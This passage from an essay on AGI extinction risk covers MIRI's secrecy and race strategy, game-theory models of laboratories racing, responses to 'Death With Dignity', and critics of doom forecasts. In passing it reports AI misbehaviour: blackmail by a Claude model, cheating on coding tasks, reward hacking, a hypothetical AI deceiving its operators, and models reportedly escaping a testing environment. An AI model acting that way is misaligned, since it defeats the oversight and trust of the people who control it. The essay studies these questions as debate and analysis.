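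One laboratory's restraint can also make another's recklessness more likely, because investors and ambitious staff may leave a laboratory that holds back for a careless one. Persuading people of the danger could make this worse, since those most likely to resign over it are the ones who would have insisted on precautions. I expect shared fears and shared rules to matter most while a few large laboratories are in front. Hobbyists and rival spy agencies have much less in common, so as the technology spreads to them, the assumption of independence becomes more reasonable and the conclusion more alarming.

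None of this arithmetic accounts for when the reckless group acts. In the chat, Yudkowsky asked what the point of a few months or years of delay would be if everybody died at the end anyway. A participant pointed out that public hostility to human genetic modification had probably delayed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could steer public fear so precisely, and thought officials might respond by demanding that their own government build AGI first. Delay is worth much more to someone who thinks researchers could solve alignment in the extra years, or governments could agree on a ban.

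### What Taylor heard in 2017

Taylor came across these arguments when she suggested convincing people at DeepMind to care about alignment. She writes in *Occupational Infohazards* that Yudkowsky and Soares called the idea too naive and thought it reasonable for MIRI to develop precursors to AGI in-house and try to reach AGI first. She concluded that they wanted her to see people at other AI organisations as rivals to beat, since discussion with them was hopeless.

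Yudkowsky did not remember telling Taylor that DeepMind would not listen, and thought it didn't sound like him. He considered Hassabis more aware of the danger than many people, and suggested he might have said something similar, such as that Hassabis might not be able to stop Google's chief executive from turning up the power of an AGI. He confirmed that he had always been open about wanting to build AGI in-house if he could, though this looked less hopeful to him in 2020 than in 2010. When Taylor described the occasion, a conversation on some couches at a research retreat, he said something like it could have happened, but objected that a nuanced discussion among several people was very different from what her readers would imagine.

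Soares did not recall saying that MIRI would do better to compete. He says he meant only that persuasion might take too long, and he remembered saying that MIRI would have better luck solving alignment before trying to persuade anyone. A listener could easily have confused the two statements, because in both cases MIRI would do its own research instead of talking to DeepMind. Taylor still maintained that Soares had called persuasion intractable.

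In reply to her earlier post about MIRI, Soares had written that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, and that the two of them had regularly misunderstood each other before she left. Nobody can now recover the exact words, but both sides agree that MIRI's leaders did not expect the leading laboratories to stop in time and that Yudkowsky would have liked to build AGI before them.

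### No good project to join

A document from November 2017, five months after Taylor left, gives a second view of what MIRI thought of other projects, and it does not depend on her memory. As Yudkowsky explained in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he had been known to complain that "there is no good guy group in AGI", and an AI researcher had asked him what a good project would need. He listed six things:

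- leaders who can be trusted with legal and practical control of the AGI;
- the ability to keep research from leaving the project, or even one part of it;
- security strong enough to stop a major government from quietly stealing the code;
- a credible commitment to the common good, in the short term and the long;
- someone with a deep understanding of alignment and the authority to act on it;
- enough money, computing power and talent for a lead of at least a year over less careful rivals.

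He thought no existing project came close. OpenAI seemed to him further behind than DeepMind in several respects, although it was doing significantly better safety research. He thought an understanding of alignment was the hardest of the six to acquire, because people without it can't tell real understanding from empty talk about risk. He thought a project could, for the moment, get it essentially only by trusting him or Soares, though he would not rule out a project led by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher.

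Much of this fits Taylor's description. The careful project needs secrecy and a head start, as in a race, and very few people are considered fit to lead it. Yudkowsky also worried that persuading another rich person, company or government to start an AGI project would by default add one run by people who didn't understand the danger. He blamed Elon Musk for doing roughly this. In his telling, Hassabis had been trying to build a safe lead until Musk set off a fashion for openness and an arms race. Persuading someone that AGI will be powerful, but not that it will be hard to control, could therefore be worse than leaving them indifferent.

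Yudkowsky still saw some hope for the other laboratories. He thought it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind closed off its research, tightened its security, put trustworthy people in charge and learned to take alignment seriously. He also thought someone who wanted a serious contender out of OpenAI could recruit its more suitable researchers into a new organisation. In his view, Larry Page, Google's co-founder, might object to efforts at alignment because Page began from decent values but wrongly expected AGI to be friendly automatically. Argument might in principle correct that kind of error. So Yudkowsky seems to have believed that people were building AGI because they were mistaken, while his plan relied on getting ahead of them.

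### Secrecy, and what came of it

A plan to stay ahead of other laboratories has to keep them from copying the work. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to have an AGI for at least a year before it could align it well enough for the job. During that time, he thought, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards and run it at full power. Even if only the main ideas leaked, he thought a rival could use them to build an unaligned AGI with about a tenth of the labour. He doubted that a company could keep a secret known to all 150 of its employees, since some of them would chat about it over a beer. He therefore thought each person should know only what their work required.

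Taylor says MIRI applied a similar rule to its researchers, who were to talk to Soares instead of one another so that he could connect those whose projects overlapped. MIRI also kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments secret. Soares remembered the policy as coming much more from the researchers. Several wanted to do closed research, and they argued at length about how much to conceal. He told them to come to him if they had trouble, mainly so that everyone would get back to work. He said MIRI changed only the default, and that he fully supported anyone who wanted to publish.

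A friend of Taylor's compared the restriction to the way cults keep their victims apart. One commenter disagreed, arguing that cults stop people from telling each other about mistreatment, whereas MIRI restricted only talk about research. Taylor answered that her research included decision theory, which was one way colleagues could have discussed whether the secrecy made sense.

Her more serious objection was that MIRI's secrecy made its case circular. MIRI justified asking for trust and money by the danger of what it knew, but outsiders and even employees could not see the evidence they needed to judge that danger. She recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already available and someone just had to put them together. He would not say how, and encouraged her to work it out for herself. She found this absurd, and later counted the secrecy among the causes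 of her breakdown. Soares said he had made the remark in exasperation, while arguing that nobody could confidently rule out AGI in their lifetimes. He said he had never had a workable design or expected her to produce one. He did regularly ask researchers to try sketching a program for a safe AGI, ignoring limits on computing power, to find out exactly where they were confused.

If Soares is right about that conversation, an open discussion would probably have cleared up the misunderstanding in minutes. Secrecy makes false impressions last longer, even when the people keeping the secrets are honest. It also slows research, and Taylor thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace. A friend who visited concluded that MIRI was mainly trying to avoid being responsible for creating a dangerous AI, rather than trying to bring about a safe one.

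In 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on the research directions it had begun in 2017, which had most excited its leaders, and said the leaders were looking for more promising paths. By the end of 2021, Soares wrote that he knew of no plan for achieving a very good future "that I believe has much hope worth speaking of". Taylor quotes both statements as evidence that there had never been a secret design for AGI. They also remove much of the practical case for competing, which was that MIRI had a better chance than others of building AGI safely. They don't show that secrecy caused the failure, since the same ideas might have failed in public too.

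When MIRI finally released the 2017 document on good projects, a staff member explained in the comments that Yudkowsky and Soares believed their past alignment research had failed, and that MIRI's leaders thought AGI was coming too soon for the existing projects to matter. MIRI now hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of different approaches. It also now thought survival was more likely if the wider community talked more candidly, and it later turned to addressing the public directly.

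### When gloom makes itself true

Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked at MIRI, pointed out to Yudkowsky a different problem with believing that nobody will listen, which is that people won't try to coordinate if they think coordination is impossible. Yudkowsky put the warning at the top of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* and conceded that at least some of the top people at places like DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to him to prefer coordinating to destroying the world. He was gloomy about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. Even then, he advised anyone who shared their preference to join whichever leading group seemed to have it too, and not to be too picky, because a world that ends in a year is better than one that ends now. "Maybe the horse will sing", he wrote, referring to the tale of a condemned man who wins a year's reprieve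 by promising to teach the king's horse to sing.

A simple game shows how Critch's problem could arise between two laboratories that would both prefer to be careful. Each chooses whether to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for the laboratory making the choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
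| **Race** | 6 | 2 |

Both laboratories do best if both hold back. But a laboratory that holds back alone gets nothing, so each one's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better only if 10*p* is greater than 4*p* + 2, which means *p* must be above one third. If *p* is 40%, holding back is worth 4 and racing is worth 3.6, but if it falls to 30%, holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 3.2.

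Now suppose that each laboratory at first thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will hold back, and someone they both respect convinces them that 30% is more realistic. Both decide to race, each sees the other racing, and both conclude that the pessimist was right. They get 2 each when they could have had 10. This kind of trust is harder to sustain with more laboratories. Suppose a laboratory has four rivals that decide independently, and one racer among them is enough to spoil the benefits of restraint. Holding back then makes sense only if each rival is at least 76% likely to do the same.

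Yet the pessimists also warn of the danger, which is a reason not to race. If racing led to extinction whether one laboratory did it or both, no laboratory could do better by racing than by holding back. A laboratory's leaders have a reason to race only if they think their own AGI would be less likely to kill everyone than a rival's. Soares noticed this belief in others when he said it was understandable that each laboratory thinks it is "better than the next guy". MIRI's wish to build AGI first rested on the same kind of belief, as did the case for DeepMind having a large lead.

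### When trust is not enough

If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 6, perhaps because the winner expects enormous profits or lasting power, the expected value of racing becomes 12*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 10*p* + 2, which is always 2 more than holding back. Even a laboratory certain that its rival will hold back prefers to race, since 12 is more than 10. Both laboratories race and get 2 each, as before, but pessimism is no longer the cause, so making them more optimistic would not change the outcome.

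The two games can look identical from the outside, because in both, two laboratories already racing have no reason to stop alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Soares used the term when he said that knowing you are in a bad equilibrium doesn't let you "teleport to a better one". Read strictly, his remark fits the first game, since the second has no better equilibrium. But he said it in passing and may not have meant it so precisely.

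*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the problem in more detail as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so a weaker team can win by being less careful. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Another number, enmity, measures how much a team minds if a rival builds a safe AI first. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind at all, and they all take full precautions. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

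Suppose that everyone knows how capable each team is, that the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the same scale as caution, and that enmity is 0.5, so a team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 0.5. If the leader takes full precautions, the second team can overtake it by reducing its own caution to just under 0.8. That gives the second team an expected payoff of nearly 0.8, against 0.5 if it lets the leader win. To remove this incentive, the leader has to reduce its own caution to 0.4. The second team would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win. The leader stays ahead, but has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity were 0.2 or lower, the leader could take full precautions and still win.

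In this model, each team correctly anticipates how careful its rivals will be, and the danger comes from how much the teams mind losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that it grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. Openness therefore may not calm a race. Two laboratories playing the first game need evidence of each other's intentions, but evidence of how close each is to AGI could make matters worse.

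The evidence about real laboratories is mixed. Yudkowsky's concession in 2021 fits the first game, at least for some of the people then at the top of DeepMind and Anthropic. So does Coxon's claim that Anthropic's staff race because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. In *hooray for stepping out of the limelight*, Soares praised DeepMind for avoiding publicity even though this probably weakened its position in the race, a small sacrifice that a laboratory bent on winning would be unlikely to make. But the winner stands to make a fortune, and racing alone may well be worth 12 to people who don't believe in the danger. A laboratory's leaders might also play the first game one year and the second the next, after investors have put in enough money to expect a return.

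A believable promise from each laboratory is enough in the first game, but in the second someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 3 for racing would leave a lone racer with 9, less than the 10 it would get by holding back. A laboratory that expected its rival to race would also do better to hold back, because it would get 0 instead of −1. The penalty would not deter Yudkowsky's hobbyists and spy agencies unless someone could find them and impose it.

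## The case that the danger is real but despair is the wrong response

In his "Death With Dignity" post, published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people who cared should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. The post distressed many readers, but he meant it as advice on how to keep working. Other people who take the danger seriously have given different advice. Some share his forecast but dislike his way of living with it, while others think the odds are better and that he overlooked things worth trying.

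### An attempt to keep people working

Yudkowsky thought the chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would leave it close to zero, and few people will work hard for so small a gain. A reader's summary, *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, describes three ways to avoid giving up. People can try to become the kind of person who keeps trying despite long odds, which is very hard. They can persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but reasoning from that false belief will lead them to bad decisions. Or they can change their goal from survival to making survival more likely. Yudkowsky recommended the third, because people can make progress towards that goal even if everybody dies.

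He defined dignity as the log-odds of survival. The odds are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from a 1% chance of survival to about 2% adds as much dignity as going from 50% to 67%.

In one of Yudkowsky's hypothetical examples, Chris Olah's research into what happens inside neural networks allows someone at DeepMind to warn that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. Yudkowsky expected the managers to carry on anyway, because the warning would be uncertain, rivals would be close behind and nobody would know how to build a system that didn't do this. He still thought it more dignified for humanity to die after a warning than without anyone having tried to give one.

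Yudkowsky also gave a practical reason to go on. He expected to be wrong about AI in many ways, and one of his mistakes might make survival easier than he thought. People could take advantage of that only if they already had the resources and were thinking clearly. He warned them not to count on it, because misunderstanding a problem usually makes the result worse, as when an engineer who misunderstands rockets builds one that explodes sooner than expected.

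Readers struggled to tell how much of this was serious, partly because the post ended by assuring an imaginary questioner that it was all an April Fool's joke. A MIRI colleague then wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The jokes were that final answer and the title, which presented death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's forecast or his way of staying motivated. His gloom was sincere, although "0%" was a figure of speech. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers about a year before, and the five replies implied chances of success between 2% and 34%, with three at 30% or above. Five people may not represent the rest of the staff, but at least some MIRI researchers did not think survival was out of reach.

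### Playing to your outs

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should try to raise the log-odds of survival, but he objected to the slogan. When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, which he found hard to feel inspired by.

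His alternative comes from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which an "out" is a card that could still win a game you are losing. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the thirty left in her deck. Playing to her outs means using this turn to make sure either card would win, rather than to make the defeat less lopsided. This gives her about a 7% chance of winning, and she can do it without deceiving herself that she is likely to win.

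Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a more encouraging name. He pictured the card player as careful and engaged, and the dying patient as peaceful but no longer fighting. Which picture works better depends on the person using it, and Ladish told anyone who found Yudkowsky's helpful to keep it. A commenter on *Okay, but isn't "playing to your outs" encouraging people to do crazy or violent things?* agreed that "die with dignity" was a bad slogan, but wasn't yet convinced that people would act sensibly on the new one.

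A Magic player also knows which cards are in her deck, but nobody knows whether humanity has any outs. Ladish therefore expected people to spend much of their time looking for them, which might mean searching for alignment methods that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would weaken the race between laboratories.

Both men worried that someone in a desperate position would plan around a convenient assumption. A person with a clever scheme might reason that if it fails everyone will die anyway, so they may as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky replied that people who think this way rarely stop at one assumption. If each has a 20% chance of being true, then after three they are planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing, and they probably haven't kept track of how many assumptions they've made. He also thought that in a field with so many unforeseen obstacles,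 a scheme that looks 40% likely to work on paper has practically no chance. Such a scheme also takes money and people away from better projects.

Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, gave similar advice in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who bets on it being easy will probably have guessed wrong about what makes it easy.

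Ladish conceded that his slogan might encourage this mistake. He distinguished between assuming something because it is comforting and working on something that has to go right for anyone to survive. Suppose every plan for survival needs both a reliable way to read an AI's goals and a treaty that allows time to use it. A researcher can reasonably work on reading goals while doubting the treaty will ever exist. But a researcher who assumes AIs will be naturally kind, because we are doomed otherwise, has no reason to check whether they are. Ladish's distinction is hard to apply because people disagree about what has to go right. MIRI doubts that reading an AI's goals would be enough, and an optimist might doubt that it is needed.

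### Two ways of counting progress

What people ought to work on can depend on whether they measure progress in log-odds or in ordinary probability. Suppose a donor thinks two cases are equally likely. If she does nothing, humanity has a 1% chance of survival in the dark case and a 50% chance in the hopeful case. She can afford to fund only one of two projects.

| | Dark case | Hopeful case | Average gain in probability | Average gain in log-odds |
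|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Project A** | 1% becomes 2% | stays at 50% | 0.5 percentage points | 0.51 bits |
| **Project B** | stays at 1% | 50% becomes 60% | 5 percentage points | 0.29 bits |

Project A moves the odds in the dark case from 1:99 to 2:98, a gain of 1.01 bits. Project B moves the odds in the hopeful case from 1:1 to 3:2, a gain of 0.58 bits. She halves both gains because each case is 50% likely. A therefore looks better in log-odds, even though B adds ten times as much probability.

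If she wants people to survive, she should fund B. Project A raises her overall chance of survival from 25.5% to 26%, while project B raises it to 30.5%. Across a thousand planets in her position, A would save about five and B about fifty. Averaging log-odds across the two cases wrongly favors A, because going from 1% to 2% is a bigger gain in log-odds than going from 50% to 60%. Log-odds rank the projects correctly if she first combines the two cases into one overall chance. Project A then adds 0.04 bits and project B adds 0.36.

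Maximising the average log-odds of survival can even mean avoiding useful information, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, which makes it 0.55% overall, and a free, harmless test would reveal which. The average of the log-odds that the test might reveal corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone trying to maximise that average would decline the test, even though the result might help them choose which project to fund.

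The donor's choice also depends on how confident she is in the dark case. If she counts in probability, she should prefer A only when she is more than 91% sure of that case. If she counts in average log-odds, she would prefer A once she is more than 37% sure. Yudkowsky sounds more than 91% sure, so he would probably prefer A on either measure. The choice of measure matters much more to people who think he may well be right but are far from certain.

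The same example shows the problem with assuming the hopeful case because the dark one is too bleak to plan for. If the donor is 95% sure of the dark case, A adds 0.95 percentage points and B adds only 0.5. But if she assumes the hopeful case, she will choose B however strong the evidence for the dark case becomes. She can reasonably weigh the hopeful case by its probability without treating it as certain.

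Log-odds are still useful when people disagree about how high the risk is. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 99% and another at 20%, and a major discovery lowers their estimates to 98% and 10%. The second researcher seems to have moved much further, since their estimate halved. But in log-odds the estimates fell by 1.01 and 1.17 bits, so the two nearly agree about how much the discovery helps. Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Finding one digit counts as about 3.3 bits of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten, so two people can agree on how much progress they have made while disagreeing about how much remains.

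The measure also helps when success takes many steps. Suppose the odds of survival are 1 to 1,000 and ten projects would each double them. All ten would raise the chance of survival to about 51%. But the first would add only 0.1 percentage points and the last about 17, so a donor who looked only at the immediate gain might never fund the first. One defender of log-odds compared the donor to a gambler who expects many more bets and so shouldn't risk everything on one that is only slightly favourable. He recommended maximising the actual probability in the long run and using log-odds as a guide to the next step. However, a donor who was sure that all ten projects would happen should already put the chance of survival at about 51%. The first project is worth funding only to the extent that others are likely to follow it.

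Yudkowsky's behaviour fits the goal of maximising the probability of survival better than the goal of maximising its log-odds. He said he had fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because extra effort mattered more then. Doubling the odds adds one bit of log-odds whether the odds are high or low, so under the log-odds goal he would have had no special reason to exhaust himself in those years. A Magic player looking for an out is also trying to maximise her chance of winning, although Ladish accepted log-odds as the aim.

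### Slowing down was an option

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thought people worried about extinction had neglected the obvious option of slowing AI down. She complained that they had spent years trying to design a superintelligence that would be safe for everyone, then rejected a slowdown as unrealistic because it meant coordinating a lot of people. She considered this a double standard, and wrote that Yudkowsky would have given up in 2005 if he had treated obstacles to alignment the same way.

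Slowing down, in her sense, could mean less funding for AI in general, a shift towards safer research, or a halt to particular work until researchers had good evidence that it was safe. She argued that societies do this all the time. Countries have largely avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement, although it might make them more competitive. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even useful technologies that nobody opposes can go undeveloped for a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

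These cases are good evidence that people don't always build whatever is profitable, but weaker evidence that they would hold back from AGI, which may promise more money and power than any of them. Grace also mentions someone in China who went to prison for editing the genes of human babies. That violation didn't threaten everyone else, but a single reckless AGI project might, so this kind of restraint is more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it.

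Grace did not think the necessary coordination required a world government. People avoid eating sand without a treaty because they can see that it would do them no good. If AGI would kill the people who built it, good information might produce much of the coordination in the same way. Others might avoid the research because their colleagues disapproved, or because countries had separately passed similar laws. She also doubted that people were as hard to convince as pessimists supposed. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and she had found Uber drivers easy to talk to about the danger, though drivers give up nothing by agreeing with a passenger. Her guess that convincing the ten most important laboratory leaders would achieve a decent slowdown is more relevant, but she admitted she had little evidence for it.

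She then questioned whether laboratories were in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build AGI. A player who builds loses 1 unit. A player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other if both survive, and each loses 10 in a catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% whether one or both build. A player who builds alone can then expect to lose 1 unit overall, so neither should build if the other doesn't. But if one builds, the other can expect to lose 10 units by holding back and only 6 by building, so it should build too.

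With the same payoffs, a player should always build if the risk is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Between those figures, each player should do what the other does. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean nothing. But under this pattern, someone who accepted MIRI's estimate of the risk would have little reason to race, while a laboratory leader who put it at 10% should build regardless of what the others did.

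Grace found that slowing down could make sense even against a rival determined to race. In one version of a more detailed model, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a laboratory that puts everything into safety gives up its 50% chance of being first. The laboratory should still do so, because half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and it is better off if a somewhat safer rival wins than if it wins without precautions. Grace thought the model was probably not very good, but better than the intuition that one must always race.

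Yudkowsky expected restraint by the leading laboratories to delay AI by perhaps a year or two, but Grace pointed out that regulation and public distaste often hold a technology back for much longer. She also thought a single year would be valuable, because some of the world's eight billion people might do something useful in that time. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020, and one year of delay might lead to another.

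Delay can also backfire. Researchers may learn more about safety by working with advanced systems, so it may be better to save the delay until those systems exist. If computer chips keep improving during a pause, progress afterwards may be more sudden. Grace raised several such arguments without claiming to settle them. She said she could go either way on particular measures, but tentatively guessed that some were worth trying. A reader who thought her essay had been very influential later complained that campaigners for a slowdown often relied on worries about jobs or copyright, which would count against many harmless technologies too. Allying with people who have those worries might slow AI down, but it could also make the public argument about extinction harder to follow.

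### What to change in an emergency

People who call AI an emergency sometimes put the rest of their lives on hold. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, argued in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022) that whether this makes sense depends on how long the emergency will last and how well anyone knows what to do about it. She thought AI might well kill everyone and might well not. She would not have been too surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years or was more than thirty years away.

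Skipping a night's sleep may make sense for someone with five hours to deal with a problem, but someone with a year will get more done by sleeping normally. People can borrow from their future in other ways, such as running up debts or calling in favours, but each works only for a limited time.

Knowing what to do matters just as much. A homeowner who must pay the mortgage or lose her house knows exactly what she needs, and may be right to take a mind-numbing job with long hours. Nobody knows as clearly how to make AI safe. Salamon thought people in this position should mostly protect their general abilities, because those were more likely to prove useful than whatever they would gain by sacrificing them. Her argument depended more on this uncertainty than on how soon AI would arrive. She suspected that even over five years, many people who were burning themselves out on a particular approach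 could do at least as much good by becoming more capable.

Salamon wanted people to develop abilities such as telling the truth under pressure, finishing projects together and understanding science well beyond AI. She also wanted more time, with AI and chip manufacturing less advanced than they would otherwise be. Much of this would help in either of the donor's two cases, and it resembles the preparation Yudkowsky recommended in case his forecast was wrong. It doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which part of the forecast would be wrong.

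Salamon's advice is weakest for someone who has a good plan and little time. A researcher with a promising method and two years left might reasonably neglect everything else. Salamon allowed that such people were more likely than others to be right to do so, though she had doubts even about them. She was more confident that it was a mistake for the people she saw exhausting themselves in more or less random machine-learning internships because they felt that AI risk required it. An intern who is too tired to take an interest in anything new has lost the ability to notice a better plan, and the work that tired them out may have had little to do with safety.

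## The case that the pessimism is unwarranted

Salamon, Grace and Ladish all think AI might kill everyone, and they differ from Yudkowsky mainly over what to do about it. Other critics think MIRI has no good reason to be so confident of extinction, whatever the right response to a smaller danger would be.

### What would count as evidence against it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that no observation could refute Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They call the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* closer to theology than to science, because it reasons at length about a being that doesn't exist yet, explains it through parables, and allows only for success or extinction. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and their essay begins with their critics' charge that the company's work will destroy the world. They have a business to defend,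 but readers can judge the argument without trusting them.

Barnett and colleagues ask what the theory predicts about the AIs that people already use, since they agree it would be unreasonable to ask to see an unfriendly superintelligence. They argue that if current training methods produce alien goals, some sign of this should appear among millions of daily conversations, yet people "rarely, if ever" catch a chatbot plotting to kill everyone. One reply is that training would make a chatbot sound friendly whatever its goals. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss anyone's good behaviour. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but it would be silly to think so without particular evidence of a plot.

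The comparison works because we know that, of the many people who have brought food to work, hardly any poisoned it. We have no similar record for AIs able to overpower humanity. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay passage by passage, points out that no known model could take over or survive without people, so none would gain anything by trying.

As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour in their online supplement, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, regular cheating on coding tasks by an earlier Claude model, and Grok calling itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human, and so are better evidence for human drives than for alien ones. S.K. counters that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, developed a persona obsessed with spirals. S.K. adds that Grok had apparently been told only not to shy away from politically incorrect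 claims, and that almost no ordinary person would respond to that by playing Hitler.

Human drives might not be much comfort anyway. A commenter replying to Barnett and colleagues thought that any one person who became superintelligent could cause a disaster, because their preferences would differ from other people's and probably be selfish. This fear is reasonable, but it differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They say that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict, whereas greed and ambition are fairly predictable.

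Barnett and colleagues complain both that friendly chatbots are evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory and that nothing could count as evidence against it. These complaints are in tension, because friendly chatbots can't count against a theory that nothing counts against. Barnett and colleagues try to reconcile them by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret the theory whenever the evidence looks bad. Doing that would break a rule of probability. Suppose someone is 80% sure of the theory and thinks next year's models are equally likely to behave well or badly. If bad behaviour would make them 90% sure, good behaviour has to make them 70% sure, because the two results must average out at the 80% they started with.

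Pessimists often reply that an argument can be sound before anything has happened to confirm it. Another commenter on the essay reasoned that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a superhuman AI presumably could too. MIRI's favourite example is the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat them without being able to predict its moves, so the outcome of a process may be easier to foresee than the steps that lead to it.

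People can be sure that Stockfish will beat them because chess programs have been beating people for decades, and because chess is a game between two players that only one can win. Critics object that the comparison assumes much of what they dispute, including that all the AIs will be on one side and all the people on the other, and that the AIs will want something people can't also have. Most trustworthy predictions of disaster also have consequences that people can check beforehand. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next week. The structural argument is a good reason to take the possibility of extinction seriously, but a probability above 90% requires a theory that has already made correct predictions about other things.

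People dispute whether MIRI has such a theory. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would get such capable systems to act in a friendly way. Some people credit MIRI with predicting the kinds of misbehaviour that AIs now show. One commenter objected that researchers had seen AIs exploit flaws in their rewards before MIRI existed. In a 1998 paper, researchers described rewarding a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without punishing it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point. MIRI's defenders have a better case when they say it expected general AI that acts as an agent when many others did not. But Barnett and colleagues also expect powerful AI, so this success doesn't favour MIRI's view over theirs.

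They also reject the analogy with evolution, because training adjusts every connection in a network while natural selection acts only on genes. A commenter replies that developers control all those connections through a rule simple enough to fit in DNA.

The two sides expect different things in the years before a takeover becomes possible. Barnett and colleagues think AIs will pass through many levels of power, and they compare the middle ones to Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but couldn't conquer the world. They expect people to notice and correct faults at that stage, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. S.K. answers with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI at the middle stage is already misaligned and nobody notices, because researchers can't read its reasoning. Events can at least partly test this disagreement. Fortune (2026) mentions that two OpenAI models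 had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment by July 2026. People noticed, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but only after the models had escaped.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

The pessimists' five conditions for survival, at 50% each, left humanity about a 3% chance. A list of six steps to extinction, each 80% likely, gives 0.8^6, or about a 26% chance of extinction. The same person might agree to both sets of figures, since 80% sounds like "probably" and 50% sounds like "who knows". But the chances of survival and extinction must add up to 100%, and these add up to 29%, so at least one of the lists is wrong. Perhaps AI could kill everyone without all six steps, or people could survive without all five conditions.

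Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is exact only if each figure is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. People often give the chance of the step by itself, which is the same only when the steps are independent. The two kinds of figures give very different results if the steps mostly depend on the same underlying facts.

| | Independent | Mostly the same cause |
|---|---|---|
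| **Extinction needs six steps, each 80% likely** | 26% | 66% |
| **Survival needs five conditions, each 50% likely** | 3% | 30% |

The 66% figure assumes a 75% chance that MIRI's general theory is right. Each step is 98% likely if the theory is right and 26% likely if it is wrong, so each still has an 80% chance overall. The 30% figure assumes that alignment is equally likely to be manageable or not, and that each condition is 90% likely in one case and 10% likely in the other. All these numbers are invented, but they show how much the assumption of independence can matter. The number of steps also matters. Although nothing about AI has changed, the calculated chance of extinction falls to 7% if someone divides each of the six steps into two and gives every new step an 80% chance.

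Soares has argued that Carlsmith's estimate was too low because he divided the question into stages. A forecaster who had encountered the pessimistic worldview around MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong between 2016 and 2019 felt social pressure to treat Soares's argument as settled. Carlsmith's method might have biased his answer, but the answer might also be low because extinction requires several things to happen. The forecaster thought both explanations deserved some weight.

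The forecaster also distrusted the concepts in the chain, because a theory can leave out things that matter in practice. A land tax, for example, seems harmless in theory because the supply of land is fixed, but somebody has to assess what the land is worth, and that may introduce inefficiencies. MIRI began work before deep learning succeeded, and the forecaster thought its early arguments seemed to describe idealised reasoning machines. Perhaps only some of its worries still apply to neural networks. The forecaster agreed that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but didn't think much followed from this about the next few decades, when the same dangers might first appear in milder forms.

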